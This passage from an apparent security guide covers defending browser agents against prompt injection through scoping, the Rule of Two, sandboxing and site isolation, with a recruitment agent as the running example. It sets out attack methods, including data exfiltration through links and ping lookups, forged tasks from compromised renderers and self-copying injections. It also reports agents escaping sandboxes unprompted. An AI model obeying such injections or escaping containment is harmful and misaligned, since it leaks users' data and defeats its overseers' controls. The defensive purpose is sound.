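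The likely reason is that some situations are much more vulnerable than others. If attacks never succeed in 99 of 100 web environments and succeed one time in ten in the remaining one, the average success rate is 0.1%. After 100 attempts in each environment, the attacker has almost certainly compromised the weak one, so 1% of the environments are compromised, instead of the 9.5% expected if every environment had the average rate. Fable 5.1's 29 failures in the September browser test were similarly clustered, all coming from 10 of the 110 environments.

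For most companies in this example, the published average therefore overstates the risk. But a company whose setup resembles the weak environment faces a 10% success rate per attempt, a hundred times that average, and may have no way of knowing this before an attack.

### Attackers search for the weak point

An attack's success rate also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. In Anthropic's September card, one version of Shade succeeded on 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 in 40 programming scenarios. Gray Swan then trained another version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded on 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. Checks on incoming content cut that to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

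Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts may give them away. This argument applies well to a private system with unusual permissions, but less well to a popular browser extension. An attacker can install the same extension, try hundreds of wordings in private and put only the best one in a profile. The company then faces a single attempt, which may be much more likely to succeed than the average wording the attacker tried.

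A test in which no attack succeeds can still miss attacks that a determined person would find. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then built a website for an attack and asked Claude Code to summarise a page on it. The agent took a series of steps that each looked reasonable and ended up running the attacker's code, although nothing on the site told it to do anything harmful. The attack succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

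Both results can be correct. The 720 clean runs are good evidence about attacks like the ones the firm tried, but Rehberger used a different kind. Anthropic observes that human researchers consistently do better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. Repeating the same 72 scenarios more times would have made the estimate of zero successful attacks more precise, but it would not have made the agent any safer against Rehberger.

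### One flaw can affect every user

Averages are also misleading when many people use the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies run the same recruitment agent, and each receives one hostile profile with a 0.1% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker can expect to compromise about one company and has almost no chance of compromising ten. But the same 0.1% average could also mean that one wording in a thousand works, and works on every company. An attacker who finds that wording can compromise all 1,000.

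The truth is somewhere between the two, because each company's setup differs a little and a model doesn't respond identically every time. An injection written for one model can work on another. In the browser test, some of the attacks written for Opus 4.7 still succeeded against later models without safeguards. Gray Swan chose attacks for its benchmark because they transfer well between models. The problem can also affect products from different companies. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got past the guardrails of several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet.

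One successful injection can also lead to further attacks. Cross describes tests in which OpenAI's red team found injections that made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and copy the injection into its email replies, files and Slack posts. A hijacked recruitment agent might write the hostile text into candidate records that a colleague's agent later reads. The number of hostile pages would then depend partly on how many attacks had already worked, and the formula with a fixed n would underestimate the risk.

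### All security leaves some risk

Companies accept some risk in everything they do, so it may seem unfair to demand perfection from browser agents. Banks, for example, tolerate some card fraud. Anthropic accepts that agents will always carry some risk, and argues that refusing to use them also means giving up more as they take on more work. A rule that allowed no possibility of failure would also exclude Vardanyan's own design, because programmers make mistakes.

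But a bank that tolerates card fraud knows roughly what the fraud costs, and it also sets spending limits, watches for unusual payments and reverses fraudulent ones. The recruitment company can't estimate its losses just from being told that a defence removes 90% of attacks. It would do better to set a tolerance for outcomes, such as a chance of less than 1% a year that an attacker obtains more than 500 records. With 20 hostile pages a year and all 50,000 records within reach, the agent would meet that target only if p were about 1 in 2,000 or less. If code reliably limited the agent to 500 records, it would meet the target at any p.

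People fall for phishing too, and a tired recruiter might well be easier to fool than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's tables compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether this is true. Even if the agent is harder to fool, it can read and send far more in a minute than a recruiter can, and copies of the same model share weaknesses that different recruiters may not. Companies also plan for staff mistakes, so a good score on a phishing test doesn't usually get a new recruiter permission to export the whole database.

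The most serious objection to enforcing the limits in code is that code has bugs. Cross describes two flaws in how Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, turned the model's output into tool calls. The flaws let an injection run unauthorised code. In Anthropic's products, the well-tested isolation components have been dependable, but a network filter that the company built itself failed and let data out, and the company concluded that the layer developers write themselves is usually the weakest.

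In the example with 500 records, suppose such a bug makes the limit fail in 1% of compromises, exposing all 50,000 records. With 20 hostile pages and p = 10%, the expected loss rises from 440 records to about 870. That is still less than a tenth of the 9,100 records the company would expect to lose with a better model and no limit. The better model would be the safer choice only if the limit failed in more than about one in five compromises.

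This calculation wrongly treats bugs as random. Once an attacker finds a bug, it may work every time until someone fixes it. Rehberger's attack, for example, worked most of the time after it was found. The company can reduce this risk by using components that many others have tested, and by limiting the damage in more than one place so that a single bug doesn't expose everything.

### When 90% is enough

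Vardanyan's sentence applies to autonomous systems that handle sensitive data. For other systems, a 90% reduction in risk can be adequate. If the recruitment agent only drafted messages for a person to send, the worst likely result of an injection would be another unwanted flan recipe in a draft. A defence that stopped nine out of ten injections would then be welcome, and nobody would need to calculate the remaining risk.

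The same is true of an agent that reads only public profiles in a browser with no logged-in accounts. An attacker who hijacked it could make it do useless work or corrupt its summaries, but would find little worth stealing.

Reversible mistakes also do less harm, provided someone notices them. Suppose the agent enters 40 profiles a day and the database keeps old versions of every record. If a recruiter checks the entries each evening, a hijacked agent can spoil at most 40 before someone restores them. If the recruiter checks only once a month, the agent could spoil about 800. By then, staff may have rejected candidates based on the spoiled entries, and some of those candidates may have taken other jobs, which is harder to undo than a change to the database.

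Quick detection helps much less once data has left the company. The recruiter can undo an edit but can't take back a candidate's salary or home address from an attacker. Detection is also harder, because the agent uses genuine credentials. Anthropic warns that when an injection makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

The recruitment company could therefore reasonably accept a 90% reduction in risk for one of the agent's actions but not for another. A few wrong entries in a database with a good change history are an annoyance, so the company might let the agent edit the database without supervision. It shouldn't accept the same odds for an export of every candidate's record. The task never requires an export, so the agent doesn't need that permission.

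## Giving each agent only the access its task needs

Removing the export permission is a first step in scoping the agent, or deciding what it may access before it starts work. Most agents start with far too much access. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) note in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that current agents have access to all their tools and data by default, and can call any tool at any time.

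A designer can begin by listing the private data the agent can read, the text from strangers it will encounter, and the ways it can change something or send data out, and then cross out whatever the task doesn't need. The recruitment agent works in the recruiter's own browser, so the private data includes the candidate database, the recruiter's messages on the networking site, and the webmail. The text from strangers includes the profiles, those same messages, and any database records copied from a profile, because an injection can survive copying.

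An agent can leak data without having a tool for sending it, so some ways of sending data are easy to overlook. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot for a summary, the prompt made it search for private data and hide what it found in a harmless-looking link, which sent the data out when the user clicked it. In another case, Claude Code's developers required approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not for `ping`. That command looks up a server's name, so an injected prompt could make the agent put secrets in the name, and the lookup would deliver them to the attacker. A browser agent can leak data in much the same way by opening a web address that contains it, so an agent allowed to open any address can also send data out.

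### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a quick check on these lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The recruitment agent has all three. It has to read the profiles, which are untrusted, so the designer has to limit its access to private data and its ways to communicate externally.

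The trifecta covers only theft. A hijacked agent that deletes every candidate record has done serious harm without sending anything to anyone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adds this kind of damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
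- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model can't see any earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants supervision, such as a person approving actions. In one of its examples, a research assistant reads any website and fills in forms there, but uses a browser with no logged-in sessions. In another, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so a person confirms each booking.

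The rule is modeled on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Since 2019, Chromium's guidelines have allowed programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, *Chromium Docs*, 2025).

Willison welcomed Meta's version in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but later added a correction that Meta's diagram is wrong to mark the combination of A and C as safe, because it can cause harm even without private data. For example, a hijacked agent with no logged-in accounts could post spam through public forms. The rule is also coarse, because saving one candidate's record and deleting the whole database both count as C. Meta says the rule should supplement least privilege rather than replace it.

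Meta allows an agent to change its configuration during a session if it cannot change back. For example, an agent might browse the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access and lose the ability to communicate. The recruitment agent could read a profile first and open the database only after losing access to the networking site. That would make data theft harder, but the agent would still have to save a record, which changes state, while a stranger's text was in its context. Under a strict reading of the rule, it therefore needs supervision whatever the order of the steps. The designer can still reduce how much private data the agent can reach and how much it can change.

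### Vardanyan's three specialised agents

Vardanyan calls specialisation the most effective defence and describes three types of agent, each with different tools.

| Type | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read pages, extract data, guide the user | Clicking, typing and opening new tabs |
| Research | Navigate, click and type, with typing often restricted to search bars | Sites outside an approved list; buttons labelled with words like "send", "post" or "delete" |
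| Data entry | Fill in specific forms within one tab or workflow | Other interactions and, often, any way to leave the site |

An assistant can guide someone through Amazon's cloud console with no risk of changing the company's servers. Vardanyan says assistants account for most of the safe production use today. But the Copilot attack shows that a read-only agent can still leak data through its answers, so the program that displays those answers should restrict links and images.

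The recruiter's task combines research and data entry, and the company could give each to a separate agent. One would read profiles without access to the database, and the other would fill in the candidate form without access to the networking site. An injection could still reach the second agent through, say, a job title, but it would achieve less because that agent could only type into a form.

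### Keeping private data out of the snapshot

The research half still receives more than it needs if the networking site shows the recruiter's messages alongside the profiles. Vardanyan's solution is to have the execution layer filter the snapshot before the model receives it, removing any container that matches the selectors (patterns that pick out parts of a page) for "Messaging" or "inbox". Even an attacker with complete control of the model can't make it leak those conversations, because it never received them.

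This works only if the filter removes the right parts. If the site renames its inbox, the selector may match nothing, and the messages will reach the model without any error. The filter should instead follow fail-safe defaults and keep only the profile container, so that a redesign leaves the agent with an empty page. The agent also shouldn't be able to take screenshots of the whole window, because they would show the inbox.

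Vardanyan's system also trims snapshots by having a cheap model read the full page and pick out the parts that matter for the task, which cut costs by about 57% on long tasks with large pages. Trimming can't replace the filter, because an injection might influence what the model keeps. The filter should run first, so that neither model receives the inbox.

### A scope for the recruitment agent

The company could write the following scope for a single agent that does both halves of the task.

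| | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Networking site | Read the profile section of the candidates on the recruiter's list | Read messages, send invitations, post or search for other people |
| Recruitment database | Create or update the record of the candidate whose profile it has just read | Open other records, export, delete or change settings |
| Webmail and all other sites | Nothing | Open them |
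| Files on the laptop | Nothing | Read or upload them |
| Browser tools | Click, type and choose from menus | Take screenshots, open new tabs or enter web addresses of its own |

Access to one record at a time is much narrower than the 500-record limit in the earlier calculation. Someone who hijacked the agent through a hostile profile could reach only their own record.

The agent could still expose other candidates' data in two ways. It keeps a running log, so if it handled 40 candidates in one session, an attacker's profile near the end could contain a request for the earlier candidates' details. Each profile therefore needs a fresh session. The agent also has to know whether a candidate already has a record, and it would see other people's records if it searched the database itself. Ordinary code can do that search and open the right record. The code should match on the profile's web address,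 because an attacker could put another candidate's name on a profile.

The scope doesn't stop a candidate from claiming a false degree, because the agent has permission to fill in that box.

### When the task changes as it runs

The company can write this table in advance, as a phone app's developer can, because the agent does the same job every day. Permissions are harder to set for a general-purpose agent because its task may change partway through. In Christodorescu and colleagues' extended GitLab example, the user asks the agent to comment on issue 745, then asks for a summary of it. The agent now needs read access to the issue but no longer needs write access. The system could erase the agent's context and work out new permissions from the new request, which is secure but loses what the agent had learned. If it keeps the context, it has to choose the new permissions while the context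 still contains strangers' text.

It may be unclear even from a single request what access the agent will need. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants it authority, and that different routes to the same goal need different permissions. Suppose one of the profiles is in Polish. The model could translate it directly or paste it into a translation website, which would then have the candidate's details. A recruiter who asked for the profile to go into the database has agreed to the direct translation, but not necessarily to sharing those details with the website.

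Models don't reliably limit themselves to what a task requires, even when nobody is attacking them. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests involving private data, and all seven retrieved significantly more than the request authorised. The specificity of the request predicted the severity better than any other factor. The problem also grew with the number of tools available, though less than proportionally, so removing unneeded tools should help.

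*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested which tools eleven models chose when each task came with three ordinary tools and three with higher privileges. Reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that models often choose the more powerful tool in such tests, especially after a temporary failure. According to *FORTIS* (2026), one reason is that a model may treat a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool that has it.

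### Deriving permissions from the request

Many researchers therefore want software to derive a policy from each request and enforce it outside the model. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a sandbox for browser agents, has people write the individual permissions in advance and uses a model only to choose among them. A website's developers or another trusted party publish a set of small policies with plain descriptions. On Amazon, one policy might allow the agent to view the shopping cart, and another might allow it to place an order below a chosen amount.

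When the user asks the agent to view the cart and check out if the total is under $50, the model identifies the site, selects the fewest policies sufficient for the task, and fills in the $50 limit. After the user confirms or edits the selection, it stays fixed and code enforces it. The model that selects the policies sees only the request and the policy descriptions, so a hostile web page can't influence the selection.

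Meng and colleagues tested the selection step on 209 shopping, travel and software-project tasks. GPT-5.1 chose exactly the right policies for 201 of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 204 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 207. Newer models may well do better. But the researchers had rewritten the tasks to make them clear and achievable, and real users are often vague. ceLLMate refuses vague requests, so "purchase a coffee maker" gets no permissions because it doesn't name a shop. It also handles only single requests so far, not follow-ups like the one about issue 745.

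Some of the errors made the permissions too restrictive. One model was asked to create a board on a shopping site and then rename it, but it left out the permission to rename. Other errors granted more access than the task required. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that normal use may never reveal errors of this kind.

Other systems derive policies differently. According to Zhou and Zhang's survey, Conseca writes a policy from context that the designer has marked as trusted, so it depends on that context being trustworthy. MiniScope selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan, but it can't be more precise than the permissions a service offers. If the recruitment database has a single "edit records" permission, MiniScope can't limit the agent to editing one candidate's record.

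DRIFT can revise its constraints during the task, which makes it more flexible but raises the question of what may justify a revision. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps with a decision from the authority to make it. If a user asks the agent to send a report to a named person, a trusted company directory can supply that person's address, but it can't approve sending the report to someone else.

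### Checking that the policy matches the request

A recruiter might ask an agent to "add the shortlisted candidates to the database". If a candidate already has a record, the request leaves unclear whether the agent may overwrite it. A model that writes the policy has to guess, and code will enforce that policy even if the guess is wrong.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a policy correctly translates a request only if it allows the same actions as the request in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous and any program that interpreted the request would be making a probabilistic judgement. Existing systems typically have a model do the translation and don't validate the result.

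The paper suggests that designers could narrow the problem by defining words like "sensitive" or "shortlisted" in advance, or by restricting how people phrase requests so that automatic checks become more reliable. Researchers could also look for a limit on how far a generated policy can deviate from the request. All of these are still open research problems.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes more practical options, though none comes with a guarantee yet. The system can show the user a readable version of the policy to approve or narrow, though this takes effort. An organisation can also approve templates for common tasks, which are easier to verify but less flexible. The recruitment agent's table is effectively a template of this kind. Someone at the company can decide once whether the agent may overwrite existing records, and that decision then applies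 however the recruiter words the request.

### What specialisation gives up

Companies sell AI browsers as general assistants. They advertise ChatGPT Atlas for planning trips and shopping across the user's tabs, and Comet for doing research and sorting email. Planning a work trip might require dates from an email, a calendar, an airline's website and a payment card, and none of Vardanyan's three types has access to all four. A company could build a specialized agent for each common workflow, but it would have to maintain them all, and they wouldn't help with one-off tasks.

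Vardanyan argues that specialised agents are also more reliable, but the paper's main performance result doesn't test this. Its agent used a broad set of tools to complete 45 of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a deliberately varied benchmark. If anything, this result shows how capable a general agent can be.

A general assistant doesn't need all its access at once. In AgentSandbox, a design by Zhang, Su and colleagues, a permanent agent keeps the user's personal details and doesn't contact outside services directly. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the data the task needs and disappears afterwards. For the work trip, the temporary agent might get the dates and destination but not the inbox they came from. A prompt injection could still hijack the temporary agent, but the attacker would lose control when the task ended.

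AgentSandbox adjusts its data-sharing rules automatically by rewarding choices that protect privacy and still complete the task. This saves the user from writing policies but makes it hard to predict what the system will release, so the design adds a firewall with fixed rules.

Kim, Choi and Lee also keep a general assistant but split it into two agents. One holds the powerful tools, and the other processes untrusted text with restricted privileges. On AgentDojo, their system cut the rate of successfully attacked tasks to zero. Their combined measure of usefulness and security rose from 27.84% to 55.67%, which still leaves many tasks that the agent couldn't finish or couldn't finish safely.

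A fixed scope suits the recruitment agent better, because its task is predictable and the company avoids the risk of a badly derived policy. A personal assistant needs permissions that change by task, but an administrator can set a limit that no derived policy may exceed, such as a ban on exporting records. The company can get some of the same flexibility in recruitment by starting a fresh agent for each new request. If the next request is to email the new candidates, the company can give the new agent the webmail's compose window and a list of addresses that code has checked, but no access to the inbox, the profiles or the database.

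## Isolating the agent's browser, code and credentials

The recruitment agent's scope forbids it from reading files on the laptop or opening the webmail. A sandbox can enforce many of these limits even when an attacker has hijacked the model.

A sandbox can restrict which files a program reads and writes, which other programs it starts, which computers it connects to, and which credentials it holds. The recruitment agent might get an empty folder for downloads, connections to two websites, and no passwords. Anthropic explains that if a credential never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it, whether through an attack, a user's carelessness or the model's own search for a way to finish its task.

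These controls can't distinguish a harmful click from a harmless one inside a site the agent is allowed to use. Meng and colleagues point out that the same click command may open an email or delete it, depending on what is at the clicked position. In the recruitment database, "Save" and "Delete" both make the browser send an encrypted request to the same server with the same session token, so an operating system that permits one will normally permit the other.

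*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a semantic gap. The company's rule is about deleting candidates, but the operating system deals with files, processes and connections. In conventional computers, each layer enforces the rules it has the information to check, so the operating system controls which folders a browser can write to, and the browser controls which cookies go to which site. An agent turns a sentence directly into clicks, with no layer in between where the company could write a rule about candidates. The company therefore needs to combine the sandbox with checks on what the agent does inside each site.

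### Three ways to contain Claude

Willison complains that sandbox products rarely have enough documentation for people to judge how far to trust them, and he welcomes Anthropic's May 2026 account of its designs as an exception. The account describes three designs for three products.

Claude runs code for claude.ai users in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Anthropic uses gVisor, which puts another layer between the program and that kernel. No code runs on the user's computer, and the files disappear when the session ends. A hijacked Claude can do little damage there, but it also can't work on the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions. Anthropic still has to protect its servers and protect its customers from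 one another.

Claude Code needs a programmer's files, so it runs on the programmer's machine, inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude can read files, but it can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. Because Claude can read so much, the network block has to stop it from sending out any secrets it finds. The sandbox adds little delay, and users see far fewer permission prompts.

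The main weakness of this arrangement is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. The user also has to understand the commands, which Anthropic considers reasonable to expect of programmers but not of office workers.

Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office workers. Its first version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and processes. Claude could access only a folder chosen by the user and its own settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the keychain, the real computer's password store. The virtual machine received a token with limited permissions for that session, and revoking it didn't affect the user's own login. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to make exceptions.

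A hijacked Claude could still damage the chosen folder, so Anthropic lets users make it read-only, or allow edits but not deletions. The folder may also contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The code has to follow the link before checking whether the location is allowed, because if it checks only the link's own location, Claude can end up outside the folder.

Virtual machines take longer to start than the operating system's sandbox, and sometimes they fail to start. In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so a failed start made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer but still runs code in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails, Claude can now still respond and help the user fix it.

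Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to any code Claude runs. But the loop handles text from strangers and now runs directly on the user's computer, so a bug in it could do more harm than before. Anthropic also moved local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. An administrator who allows one has to trust it like any other installed program.

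### Trust zones in a browser

None of these arrangements keeps one website apart from another inside the agent's browser. The security firm Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and found that this separation was often missing. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, divides such a browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

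- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, mainly those that run the model
- browsing origins, the websites that hold the user's private data, each of which is a zone of its own
- the external network, which includes attackers' pages

The agent's tools move data between these zones. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four kinds, with "CTX" standing for context.

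| Violation | What happens | Recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The model reads a hostile profile |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The model reads a candidate's record |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes a website or the browser's stored state | The agent overwrites a record |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent opens a web address containing a candidate's salary |

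INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT make up Willison's lethal trifecta. REV_CTX_IN covers harm that the trifecta leaves out. In one of Trail of Bits' attacks, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the page made the agent open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. If this happened on the recruitment database, the recruiter might enter candidates into the attacker's account.

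The recruitment agent can't avoid all four movements, since it has to read profiles and save records. As a short-term measure, Trail of Bits advises running the agent's tools in a separate browser that can't use the user's cookies, history or stored data. This keeps private data from the user's accounts out of the chat and stops the agent from acting as the user. It also makes an AI browser much less convenient, because users have to log in again wherever the agent needs an account.

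### Separating the user's prompts from web pages

Modern browsers run each website in its own renderer process, the program that displays its pages. With this protection, called site isolation, a hostile page that exploits a bug to take over its renderer still can't read the user's other sites without another bug. A browser agent has to work across sites, so its developers have to give some part of it a way around this separation.

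*Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al., 2026) examines two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions, which share a basic design. Privileged processes take the user's prompt from a panel, query the model and direct the agent's actions, while separate renderers display the pages. In the extensions, the privileged part is a single background process, and a small agent script in each renderer reads and changes the page. The privileged processes and the renderers exchange messages through a channel that the browser supervises.

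The design is sensible, but the privileged side accepted messages containing new tasks without checking that they came from the user's panel. An attacker who had taken over a renderer could send a task, and the agent would treat it as the user's. Eight of the nine products were vulnerable to this attack. The exception was WebPilot, which only reads and summarises pages. In all nine, a compromised renderer could also obtain data the agent had stored, such as chat history, the user's email address or the key to a paid model service.

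In one demonstration, which resembles the recruiter's situation, the victim had asked Nanobrowser, one of the extensions, to search for job candidates and summarise their profiles. When the agent visited a hostile page, the attack read that conversation and made the agent write a recruitment email based on it, with a malicious link. The agent then sent the email from the victim's Gmail account.

Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages wouldn't reliably stop this attack, because the forged task arrives as if the user had typed it. The attacker does need a browser bug that lets a page take over its renderer. Chrome had at least one such bug reported every two months on average between 2023 and 2025, according to Lee and colleagues. The researchers used known bugs in an old version of Chromium, so an up-to-date browser would have been safe from those bugs. But Trail of Bits found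 that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security fixes.

The repairs take a little ordinary code. The browser attaches the sender's true origin to each message, and a compromised renderer can't change it, so the background process can reject any task that didn't come from the panel. Developers can also block renderers from accessing the agent's storage and have the background process release only harmless items, such as the user's colour theme. They should keep sensitive work in the background process. Sider, an extension with six million users, instead let its page scripts read the key to the model service just to check whether a model was available.

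Only the developers of BrowserOS, one of the two browsers, had addressed the reported flaws when the paper was written. They had also replaced its background process with a small server on the user's machine. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker's web page could send forged tasks to that server, this time without exploiting a browser bug.

Checking a message's origin doesn't help when the agent reads a hostile page during normal browsing. Lee and colleagues therefore also kept web content away from the agent's planner and had a second model compare each proposed action with the plan and the user's request. These two defenses cut the success rate of injections from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in Nanobrowser. In BrowserOS, keeping web content from the planner stopped 85 of 100 attempts, and the second model caught the other 15.

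All of these injections tried to make the agent open a web address, and the researchers didn't design them to defeat the new checks, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. The separation also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that BrowserOS completed from 20% to 14%. A planner that can't read the page sometimes predicts its contents incorrectly.

### Separate profiles and logged-out modes

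A browser profile has its own cookies, history and saved passwords, so an agent in a new profile starts without access to the user's accounts. Brave creates a new profile when a user turns on its AI browsing feature, because the user's main profile is probably logged in to a bank or email account and separate storage limits the harm if the other defences fail. Brave also blocks the agent from the browser's settings pages, but warns that some risk remains.

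OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas offered a similar option, a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that in this mode the agent doesn't use existing cookies and isn't logged in to any account without the user's specific approval. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension. These offer much the same choice, because the app's browser keeps its own cookies and logins, while the extension works in the user's existing Chrome profile, with its open tabs and signed-in accounts, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

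The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends giving the agent a dedicated browser profile with only the accounts the task requires, no unlocked personal password manager, no unrelated tabs, and a controlled folder for downloads. It warns that an incognito window doesn't isolate accounts if the agent's extension and the user's logins are still available in it.

OpenAI also offers a browser on a remote computer. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that when a site requires a login, the user types the password into a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser. The model never receives the password, so an attacker can't trick the model into revealing it. But the browser stays logged in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. While the session is open, a hijacked agent can delete a candidate without the recruiter's password, so the recruiter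 should clear the session after each batch of profiles.

The recruitment agent can't use logged-out mode because it has to log in to the database. The company could instead give the agent its own database account, with permission to create and edit records but not to export or delete them. The database would block an export whatever the agent clicked, and its logs would show which changes the agent had made. Anthropic hasn't decided whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and suspects the answer is a mixture. For an agent with one fixed job, a separate account seems clearly better.

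If the company splits the task between a reading agent and a data-entry agent, it can enforce the split by giving each agent its own browser profile, the first logged in to the networking site and the second to the database. Ordinary code would copy the job title and other fields from the first profile to the second.

### How isolation has failed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which allowed code to run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a command for Claude Code to run at startup. Claude Code read the settings before prompting the user to confirm that they trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran first. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

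A browser agent may also load material at startup, such as notes from earlier sessions. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads any injection saved in its memory every time it starts. Starting a fresh session for each profile prevents this only if the company also discards the agent's saved notes, as Anthropic does with the files in its containers.

In two cases, isolation code that developers wrote themselves failed while mature components kept working. Anthropic's network filter let data out through an approved domain. In the agentic browsers, Chromium's site isolation still kept sites apart, but attackers got around it through message handling that the agents' developers had added. A recruitment company has far fewer people than Anthropic to test such code, so it should use the browser's own profiles and an established sandbox.

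Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each laptop for signs of attack. When Cowork runs in a virtual machine, this software can't see inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The recruitment company could have the execution layer send a record of each action to a server as it happens, provided the agent can't alter the record.

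### Whether capable models will escape

A more fundamental objection to containment is that models are getting better at finding weaknesses, including those in their own sandboxes. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task without any attacker telling them to. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs escaped their isolation and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

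*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such failures show incomplete enforcement, not that containment is bound to fail. The checks must also cover shared services, because the agent may be able to use a service outside the sandbox to do things it can't do directly. For example, many recruitment databases can send emails to candidates. An agent blocked from webmail could still send a message through the database, so the company would also have to remove the agent account's permission to send email there.

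According to the paper, complete boundaries are difficult to build and test, especially around large services with many functions. Being able to inspect a policy and the code that enforces it is still a strong reason to use containment, but it doesn't guarantee that a sandbox will hold against a model that is better at finding bugs than the sandbox's developers. Anthropic didn't rely on containment alone for Claude Mythos Preview, which it declined to release in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great.

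Designers can prepare for an escape by limiting what the agent would gain from it. Two of the six main mechanisms around Cowork's virtual machine operate outside the machine's own kernel, so they would still apply if Claude gained full control of the machine. If the recruitment company runs its agent in a separate profile on the recruiter's laptop, an agent that breaks out of the browser may reach the recruiter's own database session, which can export everything. If the agent runs on a separate machine with none of the recruiter's accounts, it would still have only its own limited account after breaking out.

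## Limiting which websites the agent can read and write to

Even on a separate machine with a limited account, the recruitment agent has two websites open, and its task is to move text from one to the other. The same-origin policy does little to control that transfer.

### How an agent gets past the same-origin policy

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the browser enforces the same-origin policy by labeling each page's scripts and data with that page's origin. If a script requests data whose label differs from its own, the browser refuses the request.

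A recruiter can still read a candidate's record in the database and retype it on the networking site. The policy permits this because a person has chosen to move the data. An agent does much the same thing without anyone making that choice. It reads the record in a snapshot, keeps the details in its history or memory notes, and later types them into a box on the other site. The browser has nothing to check because no script on either site requests the other's data. Running each site in its own process doesn't help either, because the agent has permission to read both pages.

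A hostile page can exploit this by injecting text that tells the agent to write down what it remembers from earlier pages. Wang and colleagues compare the injected text to a script for the agent. It does what the same-origin policy was meant to prevent, but the browser doesn't restrict it because it is ordinary text.

### Seven browsers compared

The damage such an injection could do depends on what the browser lets its agent read and do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven products in January and February 2026. They built test pages about a woman called Alice, each naming different animals she likes. One page mentioned cats and displayed a second page, which mentioned horses, in a frame. An agent that included horses when asked which animals Alice likes had read the frame.

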